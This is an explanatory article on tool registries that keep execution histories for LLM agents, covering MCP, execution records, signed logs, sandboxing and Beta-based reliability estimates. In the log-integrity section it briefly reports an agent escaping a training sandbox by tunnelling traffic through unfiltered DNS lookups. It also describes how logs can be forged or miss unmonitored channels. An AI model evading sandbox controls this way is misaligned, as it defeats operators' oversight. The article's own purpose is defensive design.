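# Tool registries that keep execution histories: health, version and trust profiles for LLM agents

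## Tools, registries and permission decisions

A tool registry lists the tools that an LLM agent may call and their versions. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions toward a goal. A tool is a function or service, such as a database query or a bank transfer, that the agent uses to read data or change something outside the model. Some registries also keep an execution history for each tool, which records the results, resource use and observed effects of past calls. Operators can then use success rates, resource use and version data to decide which tools may later run with less checking.

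Requiring a person to approve every call slows the agent down, and reviewing calls to a tool that has worked a thousand times seems a poor use of that person's attention. It is harder to tell whether those thousand calls justify removing the person. As of late 2026, the published work on this question consists of partial designs, and none reports measurements from a deployment that grants permissions to tools based on their history. Some of the designs also score whole agents or the servers that offer tools, and these scores are weak evidence about any single tool.

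### What happens in a tool call

A language model only produces output, so other software has to open a file or send a payment for it. *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for managing tools, treats every tool call as a remote procedure call, a long-established pattern in which one program asks another to run a function. The model outputs the function's name and arguments, the surrounding software dispatches the call, and the result comes back as text. The pattern is the same whether the function is on the same machine or behind a web service.

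A hypothetical company's accounting agent has a tool named "invoice-export", which collects a month's invoices into one file and sends it to the company's archive. An employee asks for the September invoices. The model has the tool's name, description and parameters in its context, and it proposes a call to invoice-export with September as the argument. This proposal changes nothing outside the model. The surrounding software checks that the tool exists and that the argument has the right form, and it makes a permission decision, which is whether to allow this one call, ask a person, or deny it. If the call is approved, the tool runs. The software then puts the result or an error message into the model's context, and the model either answers the employee or proposes another call.

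Controlling an agent depends on checking its proposed actions before they run. Sharma and Shah (2026) summarize this in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* as "Reasoning proposes. Execution enforces." They assume that a model may be wrong or influenced by an adversary, so they put the check in deterministic code, which always gives the same ruling for the same inputs. The model's confidence in its proposal does not affect the ruling.

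### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools that separate programs offer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP as open source in November 2024, and the protocol joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. Both are lead maintainers of the protocol, and downloads measure use only loosely, but the growth is still large.

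The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It runs the model, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. Servers offer the tools and may run on the same machine or across the internet. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. Servers receive only the information they need for their task, while the full conversation stays with the host. A host that keeps an execution history can therefore link a call to the request behind it and to the person who approved it, whereas a server can record only the calls it receives.

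The messages are short. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, the client first sends a tools/list request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool that contains a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and some optional fields. When the model selects a tool, the client sends tools/call. In the specification's example, the client calls get_weather with the location New York, and the server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions, and an isError flag set to false.

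MCP separates protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a failed connection or a departure date in the past. A protocol error may only mean that the client sent a malformed request. The server reports an execution error inside an ordinary result by setting `isError` to true. Anyone who counts results without this flag as successes is therefore relying on the server's own reporting, and the server's operator benefits from a high count if good numbers lead to fewer checks.

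The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. It leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the host. It does require clients to treat tool annotations, the labels a server uses to describe how its tools behave, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification does not say how to decide which servers to trust, and an execution history could be one basis for that decision.

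### Registries, gateways, logs and policies

Sharma and Shah give the fullest definition of a registry. In their architecture, tools are to an agent roughly what system calls are to an ordinary program, the only route to effects in the outside world, and the registry is the contract between the model's reasoning and the code that executes. Each entry should hold:

- the tool's name and version, with a schema and validation rules for its inputs
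- a classification of its side effects, and the capabilities an agent needs in order to call it
- rate limits and quotas
- the checks to run before a call, the outputs to expect after it, and what the audit log must contain

A capability here is a narrow permission to use a particular tool on specified resources, with parameters in a set range, for a set period, and with or without a person's approval. Because agents may discover new tools while they run, Sharma and Shah also require an admission step that classifies each tool and binds it to capabilities before its first use. Every call then passes through a fixed series of checks on schema, policy, risk and budget before it runs in a sandbox with minimal privileges. Its output is then checked, and the call is recorded in a log that nobody can rewrite. The registry entry describes what the tool should do, while the log records what it did.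 The definition includes no way to update the entry from the log.

In practice, people often use "registry" for related things, such as gateways. A gateway is a program that sits between agents and tools and routes, authenticates and can block calls. Doerrfeld (2026), in *MCP Registry vs. MCP Gateway*, compares an MCP registry to an app store and describes it as a static catalogue that typically produces no logs and enforces no per-user permissions. He assigns logging and permission enforcement to the gateway. The article appeared on the blog of Zuplo, which sells a gateway. Doerrfeld also notes that the terms are still in flux and that many gateways contain a registry.

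Once an operator adds a tool to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) gateway, any agent that can reach the gateway can call that tool, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*. AWS therefore tells customers to add a permission policy that refuses every call it does not expressly allow, and says this layer turns a list of tools into actual authorization. It also warns against a registry that exists only as a document, since agents can bypass it. It recommends that each registry entry include an approved version, the permissions the tool needs, the sensitivity of its data, the date of the last security review and an expiry date. Permission under this scheme depends on a review before use, so a record of successful calls would not extend the expiry date or replace the next review.

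The registry in the library that Ding and Stevens describe has both an execution log and a permission policy, but the policy's built-in rules do not use the log. The log records each call's parameters, results, timing and errors in a buffer of configurable size. The policy checks an ordered list of rules and returns ALLOW, DENY or ASK according to the first match. The five built-in rules look at tags that a developer has attached to the tool. They allow read-only tools, ask before destructive operations and network or file access, and deny privileged tools. A permission request includes the tool's name, arguments, tags and metadata, but not the log. Under these rules, a destructive tool that has run ten thousand times without errors gets the same ASK as one that has never been run. With a small amount of code, a developer could add a custom handler that consults the log, so that a tool's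 past calls affect its permissions.

### From a static catalogue to one that learns from use

The official MCP Registry is a static catalogue. It grew out of a community project that began in February 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and it opened as a preview that September. Each entry describes a server rather than a single tool, and gives the server's unique name, its address or the location of its code, and instructions for running it (Model Context Protocol, *The MCP Registry*). The registry verifies that a publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name. It leaves ratings to the marketplaces that build on its data, and security scanning to those marketplaces and the package repositories that host the code. The metadata of a published version is immutable, so a publisher changes an entry by submitting a new one with a new version string. Entries are not updated with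 the results of agents' calls to the server.

A simple form of write-back is to update each tool's operational status. AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management* recommends doing this through regular health checks, because a registry that lists a dead tool as available misleads every agent that consults it. The status covers only current availability and includes no record of past calls.

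*Diviner* (2026) describes a system of agents that diagnose faults in large-scale infrastructure. The system's runtime counts each tool's invocations, successes and failures, and an offline evaluation turns these counts into quality signals that influence which tools the system selects later. The registry also records which version each investigation used. This history affects selection but not permission, and the paper states that membership in the registry establishes "identity and review history, not correctness or authorization". Even if an agent should prefer a tool because it usually works, a person may still need to approve each use, for instance because the tool's rare failures do serious damage.

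Two other designs attach stricter consequences to ratings. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a design for AWS's platform for running agents, in which every entry begins as a draft. The system evaluates the entry, stores the scores in its registry record, and lets it advance to publication only if the scores meet set thresholds. If the scores later drop, the system demotes the entry. These entries are agents, so a good score covers the model, instructions and tools together. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) rates tools instead, in communication networks that largely manage themselves. An agent that asks which tools are available receives each tool's trust state, its score and the time of the last change, and can filter out tools below a minimum state. Moving a tool to "Restricted" suspends the sessions in which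 agents are using it, and moving it to "Revoked" ends those sessions and invalidates cached results.

Sharma and Shah would accept the states but distrust the score. They want agents to move between a few named states, such as normal, restricted and quarantined, in response to signals an operator can verify, such as repeated denials or a failed integrity check. They reject opaque trust scores because an operator cannot audit them. The disagreement is partly about presentation, since a state may be set by thresholds on a score. But if a state has a stated trigger, the operator can dispute whether the trigger occurred, which is not possible with only a score of 0.93.

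### The loop, and an invoice tool

Put together, these pieces form a loop in which past calls help to decide future ones:

1. The agent calls a tool.
2. The host or gateway writes an execution record: tool, version, caller, arguments, result, cost and observed effects.
3. The registry updates the tool's profile from the record. The profile may include tool health, an estimate of how reliably, quickly and cheaply the tool now does its job, and a trust score, a number meant to express how safe it is to let the tool act with less checking.
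4. When the agent next proposes a call, the permission policy reads the profile and allows the call, asks a person or denies it.
5. The call, if it goes ahead, produces the next record.

Each system above implements part of this. Ding and Stevens's library has the second step and a version of the fourth but doesn't link them, while *Diviner* has the first three and uses the result for selection. Closing the loop also changes the evidence. When no person reviews a call, the record contains no reviewer's verdict on it, so trust can reinforce itself.

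The invented company is now at the fourth step. Its registry holds 1,000 recorded calls to version 1.4 of invoice-export. The tool produced a valid file in 98 percent of them, and the median call took 2 seconds. The tool's only declared network destination is the company's archive. An employee has approved each export before it ran, and after so many approvals this feels like a formality. When the supplier delivers version 1.5, the head of accounting asks whether it can run without approval, but the registry has no recorded calls to that version.

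## What is recorded after each tool call

The head of accounting can learn about 1,000 past exports only from what the company's software recorded. Records that contain only the tool's name and whether the call succeeded give a success rate and little else. To help with a permission decision, each record must also identify the code that ran, the person behind the request, the input data and the call's effects.

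### The fields of an execution record

The table shows a record of one call to invoice-export, with invented values. The host wrote the record after an employee asked for the September invoices.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | export-0987 | Matches this record with the server's own log |
| Tool and version | invoice-export 1.4, with a hash of its code | Ties the result to the code that produced it |
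| Caller | Accounting agent, for an employee in accounts | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Task | "Export the September invoices" | Lets a reviewer judge whether the call made sense |
| Arguments | month: 2026-09 | Helps to separate bad requests from bad tools |
| Permission decision | Ask; the employee approved | Shows which checks came before the call |
| Result | One file, 212 invoices, isError false | Allows later checks of the output |
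| Error type | None | Narrows down the cause of a failure |
| Latency | 2.1 seconds | Reveals slowdowns |
| Tokens and money | 350 tokens, no fee | Reveals rising costs |
| Files touched | Read 212 invoices, wrote one export file | Reveals unexpected reads and changes |
| Hosts touched | The company's archive | Reveals unexpected destinations |

Published formats cover only part of this list. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool call record to include only the operation's name and, after a failure, an error type. It recommends including the tool's name, description and type and an identifier for the call, and lets users choose whether to record arguments and results. It has no field for the tool's version, the cost of the call or the permission decision. An operator who adopted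 the format unchanged could compute error rates, and latency from the start and end times, but could not reliably distinguish calls to version 1.4 of a tool from calls to version 1.5.

Meta's fault-diagnosis system, *Diviner*, records more about each call. Its runtime stores the version, parameters, target, time range and status, along with the incident under investigation and the worker agent that made the call. The time range matters because an otherwise correct query about the wrong hour can make a fault look absent.

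How much the caller field can hold depends on who keeps the record. The July 2026 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions and recommended, but did not require, that clients identify themselves with each request. A server may therefore be unable to identify the program that called it or group related calls, while the host can do both. A Model Context Protocol proposal describes how a client can put a tracing identifier in a request's metadata so that an investigator can match the host's record of a call with the server's.

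For the task field, the host should copy the user's request rather than rely on the model's explanation of why it made the call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on execution provenance, the record of what happened in an agent's run and which data and steps influenced which. They distinguish links of influence that the runtime emits, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. They treat declared links as the weakest, because a model can cite a document it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

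The record should include the permission decision because human review changes how to interpret the tool's results. When an employee rejects a badly chosen export, it never enters those results, so the remaining calls look better than unreviewed calls would. If the host also records rejected proposals, an operator can see how often the reviewer intervened.

ToolRegistry, the library that Ding and Stevens describe, can shorten a long result before the model reads it and save the full text to a temporary file, according to its *Changelog*. If the agent then makes a mistake, an investigator needs both versions to judge whether the missing text would have prevented it.

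### Four meanings of "success"

A count of successes may refer to any of these conditions:

- The call returned: the host got an answer and not a timeout or a broken connection.
- The output fits its schema: it has the fields and data types in the tool's definition.
- The output is correct: the file holds the invoices it should hold.
- Nothing unwanted happened: the tool changed and sent only what the task required.

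Software can check returns and schemas on every call, but returns are easy to misread. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* counts a tool's failure as a successful message, so a monitor that doesn't check the isError flag would record a failed export as a success. The protocol also allows a server to reply that it needs more input before it can finish, in which case the call has neither succeeded nor failed yet. Until a release in May 2026, part of the ToolRegistry library recognized failures by checking whether the returned text began with "Error", so a tool that fetched a log file starting with that word would have looked broken.

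A call can pass both automatic checks and still return wrong output or send data somewhere nobody approved. Suppose invoice-export answers in two seconds, with isError false and a file name, invoice count and total in the right format. However, the tool reads dates in the wrong time zone and leaves out eleven invoices from the evening of 30 September. It also sends a copy of the file to the supplier's server, because the supplier forgot to turn off a diagnostic feature. The 98 percent in the company's registry is the share of calls that return a valid file, so this call would raise it.

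### Testing an output against a second tool

*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns et al., 2026) gives an example of a well-formed result that misleads. An agent calls ping_node to check whether a machine is reachable, and the tool looks up the machine's network address in a fixed list. If a router has since given that address to another device, that device answers the ping and the agent concludes that the original machine is healthy.

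Abuzakuk and colleagues' system checks whether cloud infrastructure still matches its written specification, and it uses a tool history to catch errors. For each property, such as whether node 1 is reachable, the history holds up to K records, each from a different tool. A record contains the command with its arguments, the result and a short analysis of what the result indicates. One agent writes and runs the commands, and another may reach a conclusion only once K records exist. The researchers assume that different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way. This assumption is weaker when the tools read from the same source. For example, two tools that fetch an application's logs will give matching results if the application has stopped writing them.

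They tested the system on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in cloud applications. They ran each task five times with the model gpt-oss-120b and compared RIVA with ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In some runs they altered either the tool that reads logs or the tool that reads metrics, so that it returned an empty text without raising an error. The average success rates, in percent, were:

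| System | Working tools | Faulty log reader | Faulty metrics reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RIVA with K = 2 averaged 50.0 percent over the two faults, compared with 27.3 percent for ReAct. But the faults barely lowered ReAct's average, and RIVA scored higher with a faulty tool than with working ones, so these averages are weak evidence that the cross-check detects faults. On the tasks that require locating a fault, RIVA's success rate fell from 40 to 20 percent when a tool was faulty. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. The K = 1 result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because this version keeps both agents but drops the second record, and it does no better than ReAct.

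With K = 3 the system never reached a conclusion, because the benchmark did not offer three different ways to check one property. An operator who wants to check every result a second way will have the same problem. The company can compare invoice-export's output with a direct count of September's invoices in the accounting database, but it may have only one connection to its bank and so no second way to check results from it.

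### Where a failure came from

An invoice-export call can fail because of the model's arguments, the tool's code, the network or a service the tool depends on, such as the accounting database. The record should include the cause of each failure, so that an operator can choose which failures to count against the tool. Counting all of them would understate the tool's quality, but leaving out database failures would overstate how reliably it works in practice, because exports depend on the database.

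The error type helps narrow down why a call failed. OpenTelemetry's examples include a timeout, an unknown host name, an invalid certificate and the code 500, which web servers return for an internal fault. ToolRegistry has distinguished timeouts from other errors since May 2026, and it logs the traceback, which lists the functions that were running when the tool failed. A timeout alone doesn't identify the cause, since a slow network, a slow database or a tool stuck in a loop can each produce one.

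MCP's isError flag is less informative because the November 2025 specification uses it for external API failures, invalid inputs and business rule violations alike (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June 2025 specification listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors but "invalid input data" as tool execution errors (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A proposal from Model Context Protocol pointed out this ambiguity and argued that a model can often correct its own arguments if it sees the error message, so the November version lists input validation among tool execution errors. A server that moves to the newer version may show more failures even though its tools have not changed. An operator can separate records from before and after the move by storing the protocol version, for which OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists an attribute.

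*Diviner* sorts outcomes by what an investigator may conclude from them. Returned data is possible evidence. A valid empty result can count against a hypothesis, but only for the system and period that the query covered. An invalid or denied request, a timeout or a fault in the service behind the tool is recorded as a failure but is not evidence about the incident. Each evidence record also names the service that supplied the data, so an operator who sees several tools fail together can look for a shared cause. The sorting works only if the service reports its failures. The faulty tools in RIVA's experiment returned empty texts without an error, and *Diviner* would probably classify such results as valid.

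*Diviner*'s counts of successes and failures help determine which tools it selects later. When it chooses among skills, its written diagnostic procedures, quality only decides between those that are similarly relevant, so that a popular procedure does not displace a suitable one. A second evaluation uses the saved runs to compare whole investigations with the causes that engineers later confirmed. *Diviner* found the exact cause in 45 percent of scored cases and a useful direction in 60 percent. These figures do not measure any one tool, because the model, the tools and the written procedures all contributed to them.

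A log can show that an agent used a result before making a decision, but not whether the decision would have been different without it. Wang and colleagues explain that finding this out requires replaying the run, changing or removing a step, or tracing how the data flowed through the run. *Diviner* replays past investigations with the responses it captured at the time, so engineers can compare two versions of a procedure on the same evidence. But a replay does not reproduce live permissions, rate limits or timing, so a failure caused by one of these may not reappear.

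### Failed calls behind a good final answer

When a tool call fails, an agent often finds another way to finish the task. Suppose invoice-export times out, so the agent queries the accounting database, assembles a file and uploads it to the archive. The employee gets the September invoices, and the task appears to have succeeded. If the registry credits every tool used in a successful task, it records a success for invoice-export even though the call failed. The agent's file may also be worse, for instance because it includes draft invoices that invoice-export would have left out.

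Commonplace's *Apparent success is an unreliable health signal in framework-owned tool loops*, an early-stage note on agent design, uses the term "fallback success" for a run in which a tool call fails but the agent completes the task another way. It argues that agent software usually reports such a run as an ordinary success, so the broken script or expired password that caused the failure goes unfixed until someone reads the logs. The software could tell the user about the workaround at once, or a later process could search the logs for failed calls. Searching the logs is often enough for repairs, but the user needs to know immediately if the workaround changed something they rely on.

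Both approaches require a record of every attempt, including the ones the agent corrected. RIVA's history omits corrected attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. When a command has wrong arguments, the agent fixes it and stores only the run that worked. The history also omits the agent's searches for a correct service name. Abuzakuk and colleagues found that the agent had to repeat these searches, which added steps and reduced accuracy.

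Calls can also go unrecorded when the model calls tools indirectly. Since July 2026, ToolRegistry has let a model write a short program that calls several tools. The library applies the same permission checks and logging to each of these calls as to an ordinary call, and gives them an identifier so an operator can find them later.

### What the server returned and what it did

A result contains only what the server sent back. The message "file exported" does not show which files the tool opened or where it sent them. Whether the company can find out depends on where the tool runs.

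A company that runs a tool on its own machine can confine it to a sandbox and monitor what crosses its boundary. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this for agent jobs. Each job runs in a small virtual machine without a network card, and everything that leaves it passes through channels on the host computer. A signing program that the agent cannot reach approves or rejects each command started from the host, each outgoing connection and each file change before it takes effect, and signs the record. Passwords and keys stay on the host, which inserts them into requests to approved destinations and logs each use. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, 46 of them decisions.

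Under Ghosh's default rules, a connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. If the company ran invoice-export this way, it would discover the stray upload to the supplier on the first export. But the system does not record each program that another program starts inside the virtual machine, and it records only the destination of most encrypted connections unless the operator turns on inspection. If invoice-export sent payroll files to the company's archive along with the invoices, the record would show a permitted connection to a permitted host.

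With a remote tool, the company sees only its own request and the server's response. It can confirm the effect it wanted by checking its archive for the exported file. It can't confirm that the supplier kept no copy, and any log from the supplier is only the supplier's own account. The fields for files and hosts should therefore read "unknown", because "none" would make the tool's record look clean when the company only lacks evidence.

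### Who can write to the log

The host or gateway should write the record used to decide how much checking a tool gets, and neither the model nor the tool's server should be able to write to it. The operator also has to protect the log from later changes. An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits to old ones. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous entry, which is a short value computed from its contents. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one, so the tampering is visible.

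Anyone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so Tracekit, the recording program Ghosh builds on, also signs each record. How much protection this gives depends on who can reach the signing key. If the signer runs under the same user account as the rest of the system, any of that user's processes could forge a record. If the signer has its own account, an administrator or anyone who controls that account still could. A witness on another machine can countersign the state of the log at intervals, and would detect a later rewrite of what it countersigned. All the records Ghosh reports come from signers that share the user's account, which is the weakest arrangement.

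Even a well-protected signature shows only that nobody changed the record after signing. Ghosh states that a verified record does not prove that the job was correct or harmless. The system labels as untrusted any observations that depend on data from inside the virtual machine.

Missing entries are a separate problem because a reader cannot tell whether an event didn't happen or wasn't recorded. When Ghosh's system cannot store an essential record, it stops the job and logs how many records it lost. A log also misses activity on any channel that isn't monitored. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report of an agent that reached an outside chatbot from a training sandbox by hiding its traffic in DNS lookups, which the network filter did not cover.

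Such protection seems to be uncommon. Wang and colleagues compared monitoring and provenance systems and found no mention of signing or tamper-evidence in their descriptions. They collected their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, not by an exhaustive search, so they may have missed systems with these features. A registry that pools records from many companies also has to deal with participants who submit false reports, because signing does not prevent them from doing so.

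### The privacy of stored arguments

The fields that help most in an investigation are often the most sensitive. Records of invoice-export calls may contain customers' names and amounts owed, so a log that many engineers can read could expose data that the accounting system keeps from them. OpenTelemetry marks arguments and results as possibly sensitive and leaves them out unless the user opts in. It recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the model's instructions, inputs and outputs separately, under their own access controls, and put only a reference in the trace.

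A log can also store a hash of the content instead of the content itself. Ghosh's system exports each observation as a salted keyed hash, along with its size. A reader cannot recover the content from the log alone, but someone who already has the content and the secret values used to compute the hash can check the content against the hash.

Storing only hashes of arguments and results makes later checks harder. If the company discovers in November that invoice-export has been dropping invoices from the last evening of each month, it needs the old arguments and results to find out which exports were incomplete. It could keep the full content for a year under restricted access and only the hashes after that, but then it couldn't tell whether older exports were correct unless the original files survived elsewhere.

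## Tool health: estimating reliability and resource use

The company's registry can use its 1,000 records of invoice-export to estimate the tool's health, meaning how often an export now succeeds, how long it takes and what resources it uses. Availability is only whether the tool responds, so a tool that answers every request but leaves out eleven invoices is available but in poor health. Health also differs from safety. If invoice-export delivers every invoice correctly but also sends a copy to an unapproved server, its health is still good, because the copying doesn't stop it from doing its declared job.

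### From counts to an estimate

Suppose the company has two tools that read scanned receipts. The older one has succeeded in 48 of 50 calls and the new one in 5 of 5. The new tool has the higher raw success rate, 100 percent against 96, but five calls are too few to show that it is more reliable. A tool that fails 20 percent of its calls would still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time.

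A better method treats the tool's true success probability, p, as unknown and works out how plausible each value is, given the record. Before any calls, a uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the calls are independent, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes and f failures is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. Multiplying the prior by this expression, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Its mean is

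(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The reliability estimate equals the success rate the tool would have with one extra success and one extra failure. Five successes in five calls give 6/7, or 0.857, and 48 successes in 50 calls give 49/52, or 0.942.

The mean doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so an operator should also compute a lower bound, such as the value that p has a 5 percent chance of falling below. For the new receipt reader, the chance that p is below L is L⁶, so the bound is the sixth root of 0.05, or about 0.61. Records that include failures need a numerical calculation, which any statistics package can do.

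| Tool | Successes | Raw rate | Mean estimate | 5 percent lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New receipt reader | 5 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.61 |
| Old receipt reader | 48 of 50 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.88 |
| invoice-export 1.4 | 980 of 1,000 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.97 |
| invoice-export 1.5 | 0 of 0 | none | 0.500 | 0.05 |

The old reader has both the higher mean and the higher lower bound, but under the same assumptions there is a 29 percent chance that the new reader has the higher success probability. The last row gives the estimate for version 1.5 if none of version 1.4's history carries over.

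This calculation is a standard result in probability textbooks. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied it to online trading, rating buyers and sellers from feedback on their transactions. In the paper's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one produce a rating of 0.8. The counts need not be whole numbers, so an export that contains 190 of 200 invoices could add 0.95 to the successes and 0.05 to the failures. The method also requires that ratings be independent and that none be counted twice. Tool calls often break the independence assumption. For example, if an agent retries an export ten times during one database outage, the registry records ten failures with a single cause, and the lower bound is calculated as if there were more evidence than there is.

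The calculation also depends on outcomes that distinguish good calls from bad ones. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, reports that its developers checked their stored data and found that the system's Beta estimates had never moved from 0.5. One component rated 37 information sources over 629 observations, all with a recorded reward of 0.5. More data of this kind would narrow the distribution around 0.5, so the estimate would look increasingly certain without containing any information.

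### Forgetting old results

The Beta estimate assumes that p stays fixed, which ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call a static model. But p can change, for example when a password expires. Suppose invoice-export succeeds in 980 of its first 1,000 calls and then fails the next 20 in a row. Its lifetime success rate is still 96 percent, but an employee who needs an export now should expect it to fail.

A registry can limit the influence of old results in two common ways. A sliding window counts only the most recent calls, such as the last 20 or 100. Exponential discounting multiplies both stored counts by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new result. The combined weight of all results is then at most 20 calls when λ is 0.95, and at most 100 when λ is 0.99. Jøsang and Ismail recommend discounting in this way because it requires storing only two numbers per tool, whereas a weighted sum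 over the full history requires every past result.

The next table applies these methods to invoice-export, with the mean estimate in percent. It assumes the earlier failures were spread evenly over the 1,000 calls.

| Results counted | Before the 20 failures | After them | Drop from one chance failure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 97.9 | 96.0 | 0.1 |
| Last 100 calls | 97.1 | 77.8 | 1.0 |
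| Last 20 calls | 93.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.99 | 97.1 | 79.6 | 1.0 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.95 | 93.6 | 36.5 | 4.5 |

A short memory reacts quickly to real changes, but also to chance. A tool that works 98 percent of the time has two or more failures in about 6 percent of all 20-call windows, so an alarm set at 90 percent would go off fairly often with nothing wrong. A short memory also can't establish that a tool is highly reliable, since even 20 successes in 20 calls give a lower bound of only 0.87 on its success rate. An operator can keep a short-memory estimate to detect faults and a long-memory one to describe the tool's usual performance.

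The estimate also recovers slowly. If someone renews the expired password and the next 20 exports succeed, the estimate with λ at 0.95 is still about 74 percent. The choice between discounting by call and by date matters for tools with irregular use. Employees run most exports at the end of the month, and discounting by call leaves the estimate unchanged during the quiet weeks between. Discounting by date reduces both counts in those weeks, so the mean moves back toward 0.5 and the lower bound falls, reflecting the lack of recent evidence about the tool.

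### Different tasks, arguments and models

A single success rate can also hide differences between kinds of calls. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 exports covered ordinary months, and 891 of them succeeded (99 percent). The other 100 covered months with more than a thousand invoices, and only 89 succeeded. The overall rate of 98 percent is too low for ordinary months and much too high for large ones, where the lower bound is about 0.83. If the company grows until half its exports are large, the overall rate will fall to 94 percent even if the tool doesn't change.

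These differences are especially large for tools that are themselves AI models. *ToolMem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two image generators, of which SDXL-Base is better at drawing short text. The system summarizes each tool's strengths and weaknesses from past results, and the agent retrieves the relevant notes when it gets a new task. On two benchmarks, this agent chose the best tool 21 and 24 percentage points more often than an agent without the memory. The notes also reduced the average error in predicting how good a text tool's answer would be by 14.8 percent. Most of that gain came from the two weakest text models, and the error rose slightly for the strongest open model. Giving the agent raw past examples instead of summaries nearly doubled the error for that model, so a registry that only retrieves similar old calls may make predictions worse.

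The calling model also affects the rate. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, attributes nearly two thirds of the failures it diagnosed to the model's reasoning. For some weaker models, however, failed tool calls were the main problem. A tool that many weak models call can therefore look less reliable than an identical tool that strong models call.

The cause of a failure suggests how to group it. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) lists failures from empty parameters, missing files, a missing browser and errors in an outside search service. Empty parameters usually point to the model, and a missing file or browser usually points to the model or the computer's setup. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, note that a failed call can reveal a missing precondition, a condition that must hold before the tool can work. If invoice-export fails whenever the accountants haven't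 closed the month, the agent should check that the month is closed before it calls the tool. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway that counts errors by tool, server and error class so that operators can tell temporary network problems from defects in a tool.

Finer groups contain fewer calls. If invoice-export has handled three foreign-currency exports and one failed, the raw rate of 67 percent is very uncertain. Partial pooling lets a small group borrow evidence from the whole record. The registry treats the overall rate as if it came from m earlier calls in the group, so the estimate for s successes in n calls is

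(s + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

With m set to 20, the estimate is 94 percent for foreign-currency exports and 90.5 percent for the 100 large exports, close to their own rate of 89 percent. If groups tend to differ widely, m should be small. The choice of m also affects how to interpret the estimates, because at 20 the foreign-currency figure comes almost entirely from exports in the company's own currency.

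### Resource profiles

A resource profile describes the time, tokens, money and data volume a tool normally uses, along with the network destinations it contacts. For time, a median and a high percentile are more useful than an average. If 95 exports take 2 seconds and five take a minute, the average is 4.9 seconds, which describes none of them. The median is 2 seconds, the time a typical export takes. The 99th percentile is a minute, so an agent that gives up after 30 seconds would abandon some exports.

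Output size varies even more. For Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, researchers launched 1,470 MCP servers and had a model write and run test calls for their tools. Across the 1,312 tools that the test program called successfully, the median output was 98 tokens and the mean was 4,431. One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than many models' context windows can hold. The researchers recommend that developers publish each tool's expected token count and latency.

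Cost figures should include failed calls. AgentX, a platform for building and monitoring agents, lets an operator set a price per call and applies it to failed calls too, because outside services charge for requests even when they fail. A tool that costs 2 cents per call and fails half the time costs about 4 cents per success if the agent keeps retrying, so a 3-cent tool that rarely fails would be cheaper. *FlexiFlow* (2026), which describes a system for switching between models in machine-learning workflows, similarly combines reliability and resource use. The system learns success probabilities, using Beta estimates, and runtimes, and aims to minimize total expected runtime.

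A departure from the profile can have several explanations. Suppose an export normally takes 2 seconds and sends 4 megabytes, and one day it takes 6 seconds and sends 12:

- If the month has three times as many invoices, the task is heavier and the use per invoice is unchanged.
- If the number of invoices is normal, the tool may be faulty, for example because it resends the file each time a confirmation gets lost.
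- Its behavior may also have changed, so that it now sends data it didn't send before.

The invoice count and the list of destinations help tell these apart. If only the time had increased, a slow database would be a likely cause, and other tools that use the database should have slowed down too.

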